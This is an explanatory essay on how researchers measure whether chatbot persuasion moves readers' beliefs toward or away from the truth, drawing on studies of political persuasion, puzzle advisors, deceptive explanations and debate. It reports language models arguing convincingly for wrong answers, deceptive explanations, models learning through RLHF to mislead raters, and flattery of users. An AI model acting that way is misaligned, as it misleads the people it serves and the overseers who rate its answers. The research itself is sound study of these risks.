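Whether a text is faithful doesn't determine whether what readers learn from it is true, so tests of faithfulness don't measure how a model's text affects people's beliefs. Researchers have to study the readers to measure that. Most of their experiments measure how much a text changes readers' beliefs, and only some measure whether the change brings those beliefs closer to the truth.

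### How researchers measure persuasion

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people that their town should replace its water pumps. They could proceed like this:

1. Ask 1,000 people how strongly they agree with the plan, from 0 to 100. The average is 50.
2. Randomly assign half of them to discuss the plan with a chatbot that has instructions to argue for it. The other half, the control group, chat about gardening.
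3. Ask everyone again. The average is now 62 in the first group and 53 in the control group.
4. Ask once more a month later. The averages are now 56 and 52.

The effect is 62 − 53 = 9 points. The group that heard the argument rose by 12 points, but the control group rose by 3 without hearing it, perhaps because a burst pipe was in the news that day or because being asked the question made people think. A month later the effect is 56 − 52 = 4 points, about 44% of the original.

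Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the conversations start. If people could pick their own topic, those who picked the pumps might already have been more open to the plan.

### Why the average shift is not enough

This method works for any opinion and doesn't require anyone to know whether the opinion is true, which is also its weakness. Suppose readers accept 50% of a set of claims, half of which are true and half false. They then read one of two texts about the claims. Text A raises acceptance of both true and false claims to 70%. Text B raises acceptance of the true claims to 65% and lowers acceptance of the false ones to 35%.

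average shift = (change for true claims + change for false claims) ÷ 2

gap = acceptance of true claims − acceptance of false claims

| | Average shift | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | (20 + 20) ÷ 2 = 20 points | 70 − 70 = 0 points |
| Text B | (15 − 15) ÷ 2 = 0 points | 65 − 35 = 30 points |

A's readers are right no more often than before, even though A produces a large average shift and B produces none. A's readers accept 70% of the true claims but reject only 30% of the false ones, so they are right about 50% of the time overall. B's readers are right about 65% of the time.

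A can be the better text when nearly all the claims are true. If 90% were true, A's readers would judge 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66% of them correctly, and B's readers still about 65%. Becoming more trusting in general can therefore make readers more accurate, provided that whoever chooses the claims is nearly always right. A's readers depend on that person completely, because they can't use the text to tell the true claims from the false.

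The gap can also change how we read a result. In Palod and colleagues' small experiment, the acceptance rates give a gap of 21 points for participants who saw R1's trace and about 8 points for those who saw only the answer. On these figures, the traces helped readers more than they misled them.

### Questions with a right answer

Researchers need questions whose answers they know to measure the gap. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in physics, probability and logic, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. Participants answered 30 such questions and then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

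In the first experiment, each participant's last discussion was about a question they had been unsure of. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, always argued for the answer the participant hadn't chosen, and 79% of participants switched to it. Participants' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The model persuaded 76% of participants when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance. Its side of the conversation worked much like text A.

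A gap did appear when participants had been surer of themselves. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from all four of their experiments, keeping only those in which the truth of the model's answer had nothing to do with its earlier record. Overall, the models won over 81% of participants when arguing for the right answer and 71% when arguing for the wrong one. A statistical model fitted to these conversations gives the following estimates:

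| Participant's starting confidence | Won over to the right answer | Won over to the wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

Most of the gap comes from the fall from 82% to 60%, that is, from people who were right, knew it, and wouldn't budge. They brought the knowledge with them. This is discouraging for the trainee with the pump, since people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know. (The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the data, so it needs repeating.)

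Hearing reasons for an answer also seems to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the third experiment, some participants had no conversation and saw only a message stating which answer was correct. Among participants who weren't told how they had done, conversations about the first four questions persuaded 81% to accept right answers and 48% to accept wrong ones. The message alone persuaded 25% to accept right answers and 32% to accept wrong ones. However, each participant's advisor was either always right or always wrong on those four questions, so trust built up along the way could have contributed to the difference.

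People can also protect themselves by learning which advisors to ignore, but only if somebody tells them when they have been misled. The last question in the third experiment was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer on it.

| | Advisor right on all four earlier questions | Advisor wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|
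| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% gave in | 21% gave in |
| Participants did not learn them | 38% gave in | 48% gave in |

The advisor's record made no reliable difference when participants got no feedback. When they did get feedback, they mostly stopped listening to the bad advisor. But two-thirds of those with a good advisor let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been sure of, so a good record can mislead people when the advisor is wrong.

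The fourth experiment compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human participants who played the advisor. On the last question, the model persuaded 78% of the people it advised when it argued for the right answer and 63% when it argued for a wrong one. Human advisors persuaded 65% and 33%. The gap was about twice as wide for human advisors, although the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. Human advisors were noticeably bad at defending falsehoods, particularly ones they didn't believe, and models don't have this difficulty to the same degree.

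### Political opinions and the accuracy of claims

Many of the largest experiments concern politics, where there is often no agreed right answer. Researchers then can't calculate a gap for the opinion itself, but they can still check the factual claims a model makes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

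Conversations persuaded people more than reading a single message did. With GPT-4o, a conversation had a 41% larger effect than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers also instructed the models to persuade in different ways, such as by telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. The instruction to supply facts and evidence was the most effective, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point.

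That sounds like good news for rational persuasion, because facts and evidence are what Johnson wanted arguers to supply. But the facts were often wrong. A language model with web search checked 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 78% under other instructions and only 62% when the instruction was to supply facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same trade-off in several of their comparisons, though not all:

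| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Llama models, with replies chosen for predicted persuasiveness | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Llama models, with training on persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| Largest Llama model, told to use made-up information | −0.7 points (not significant) | −2.5 points |

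The last row suggests that false claims weren't what persuaded people, since a model told to invent information should then have done better. The researchers take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of whatever makes models persuasive. The evidence is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, which could hardly have had much effect either way. More usefully, they also found that the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims.

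Someone who remembered everything in the most persuasive conversations would learn more than from an average one, but would also be misled more. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. Conversations of this kind contained 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. That works out to roughly 15.5 true claims instead of 4.7, and 6.6 false ones instead of 0.9.

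### Models against expert persuaders

The same group then asked whether skilled people could do as well. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, models and human persuaders held 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the four experiments were about ten British policy questions, and the control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The best persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The models were ahead of every group:

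| Human persuaders | Models' lead |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters, after coaching with the model that beat them | 4.1 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the issues and researched them in advance. They took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, whereas the models produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

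The researchers assigned people to the slowed-down model at random, so length and speed clearly account for much of the lead. Whether the claims themselves contribute to it is less certain. Across 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But slowing the model down also made people enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood, though their ratings of its arguments fell more.

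Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each additional claim might persuade a little more, or that more claims make it more likely that one will suit the reader. Alternatively, people might take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. The first two could be rational persuasion, but the last is closer to the advertising Johnson complained about, which only looks rational. We can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right.

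Accuracy had little to do with persuasion, whatever the mechanism. The number of *accurate* claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Participants' ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. So we can't use people's sense of having learned something as a substitute for checking whether the claims are accurate.

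The effects also faded. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not detectably different from zero. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a model raised the average gift by about 21p and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation some months later. One conversation with a chatbot probably won't change anyone's politics permanently, but nobody knows the effect of many conversations.

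### Honest and deceptive explanations

None of this separates the effect of a false *reason* from the effect of a false answer. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tried to do so in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. They had 1,192 Americans rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read a verdict from a language model, and rate the statements again. About half the participants rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia. Some saw only a verdict, such as "This is TRUE", and others saw a verdict followed by an explanation. In each group the verdicts were sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive. GPT-3, now a very old model, generated the text.

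A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the deceptive verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Explanations therefore made the deception more effective, but the verdict alone accounted for most of the change in belief.

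Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They hadn't planned this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect where people's ratings started. Someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down by three after a deceptive one. If participants started out mostly right, deceptive explanations would have had more room to move them even if they were no better written.

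The researchers mislabeled one of the trivia statements that the preprint uses as an illustration, which is another reason for caution about the materials. They count "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and they count as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are orange, so a participant who believed the "deceptive" explanation would have been right. The error doesn't affect the results for headlines.

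The researchers also sorted the explanations by whether the verdict followed validly from them. Invalid explanations persuaded less. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid, but there was no significant difference for true headlines. (One sentence in the preprint calls the 0.35-point difference an increase, but the figures and conclusion show a decrease.) The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), covers only the 589 participants who rated headlines. It draws the same conclusion and recommends teaching people logic.

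Logic would help readers detect some deceptive explanations. "The pump is running, because its lamp is lit" has a true premise, and a reader who notices that the lamp shows only power will reject the conclusion. But if an argument is valid and its conclusion is false, at least one of its premises must be false, and logic can't show which one. The reader has to know something about pumps or look it up. Most of what the fact-checkers objected to in the political conversations was factual error of this kind.

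Thinking they knew the topic didn't protect participants either. Those who rated their own knowledge of a headline's topic more highly were more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. This doesn't necessarily contradict the puzzle experiments, in which confident people were harder to mislead, because the resistance there came from people who were confident and right. Danry and colleagues asked people only how much they thought they knew.

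### Training on approval

In these experiments the researchers told the models to persuade or deceive. A model could also become misleading without being told to, if its training rewards it for convincing people. Training on people's approval is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). If raters approve of a wrong answer because it comes with a plausible argument, training will make plausible arguments for wrong answers more common.

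*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) concludes that training with an imperfect reward led models to exploit raters' weaknesses and persuade them even of wrong answers. For comparison, the researchers trained other models on true correctness. They rewarded question-answering models only for right answers, and programming models only for programs that passed every test. These models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. Their explanations were mostly unconvincing because nothing in the training had improved them, and raters tended to say they were unsure.

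So each kind of training improved what it rewarded. But a correct answer with a bad explanation doesn't persuade people of what is true either. R1-Zero's hard-to-read traces were a similar problem.

A later result, from the 2025 political experiments, is similar. At each turn, a Llama model generated at least 12 candidate replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. The share of accurate claims fell slightly, by about two points, even though nobody asked for falsehoods. But the replies were selected for persuasion, not approval. Training on conversations that had already persuaded people also raised accuracy by nearly five points, so pressure to persuade doesn't always make a model less truthful.

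Such training may also encourage flattery. In the puzzle experiments, participants were more likely to give in if the advisor flattered them early on. This is only a correlation, but flattery is not a reason to believe a claim about billiard balls. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of its conversations on comparable questions, and GPT-4.5 in 40%, so developers can apparently reduce it.

### When persuasive models make people more accurate

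Persuasive text can also do good. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), conversations with a language model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. The researchers followed participants for two months. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the study as evidence that supplying information is an effective way to persuade, and that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed.

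But they also cite a 2026 paper by Costello and colleagues, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, so a model can push people either way. In the first study, the researchers had the model argue for what was true, as though text A had been used only on true claims. That study's result is still valuable, because many people had thought that facts could not change a committed conspiracy theorist's mind. But it isn't evidence that people can tell when a model is misleading them. Testing that would require having models argue for both true and false claims in the same experiment and measuring the difference in how much they persuade people.

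Debate doesn't require anyone to know in advance which side is right. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models argue for different answers to a question over several rounds, and a judge chooses between the answers. Each debate also has a version in which the models exchange answers, so that neither answer benefits from always coming first. Judges chose the correct answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive.

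This is consistent with the experiments in which a persuasive model led people astray, because a stronger persuader in a debate faces an equally strong opponent. If each debater would add 20 points to the support for its own answer, the two effects cancel out, leaving only any advantage that comes from arguing for the truth. The effects of length and speed also cancel out if both debaters have the same space. Each debater also has a reason to point out the other's false claims. People in the political conversations mostly failed to notice such claims on their own.

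Debate works only if the truth is easier to defend. The puzzle experiments provide some evidence that it is. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the question is when it will be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded 54% of the time. Across all the experiments, models conceded in 8% of the conversations where they defended a wrong answer, and in one of the 1,467 where they defended a right one.

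This advantage may be shrinking. GPT-5 didn't concede once in 702 conversations. The researchers had removed the sourdough question by then, but GPT-4.5 had conceded on the remaining questions too, in 4.6% of the conversations in which it defended a wrong answer. A model that never concedes can still lose a debate if its opponent shows the judge where its reasoning fails. But the judge has to be able to follow the explanation, which is harder on most subjects people need advice about than it is on sourdough starters.

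The trainee has sent his supervisor a chatbot's case for replacing the pump. She could try a small debate of her own by asking the same chatbot for the best case for keeping it. She will probably find both convincing, but where the two cases differ on something she can check, such as the age of the seals or the price of a new motor, she will know what to look up.
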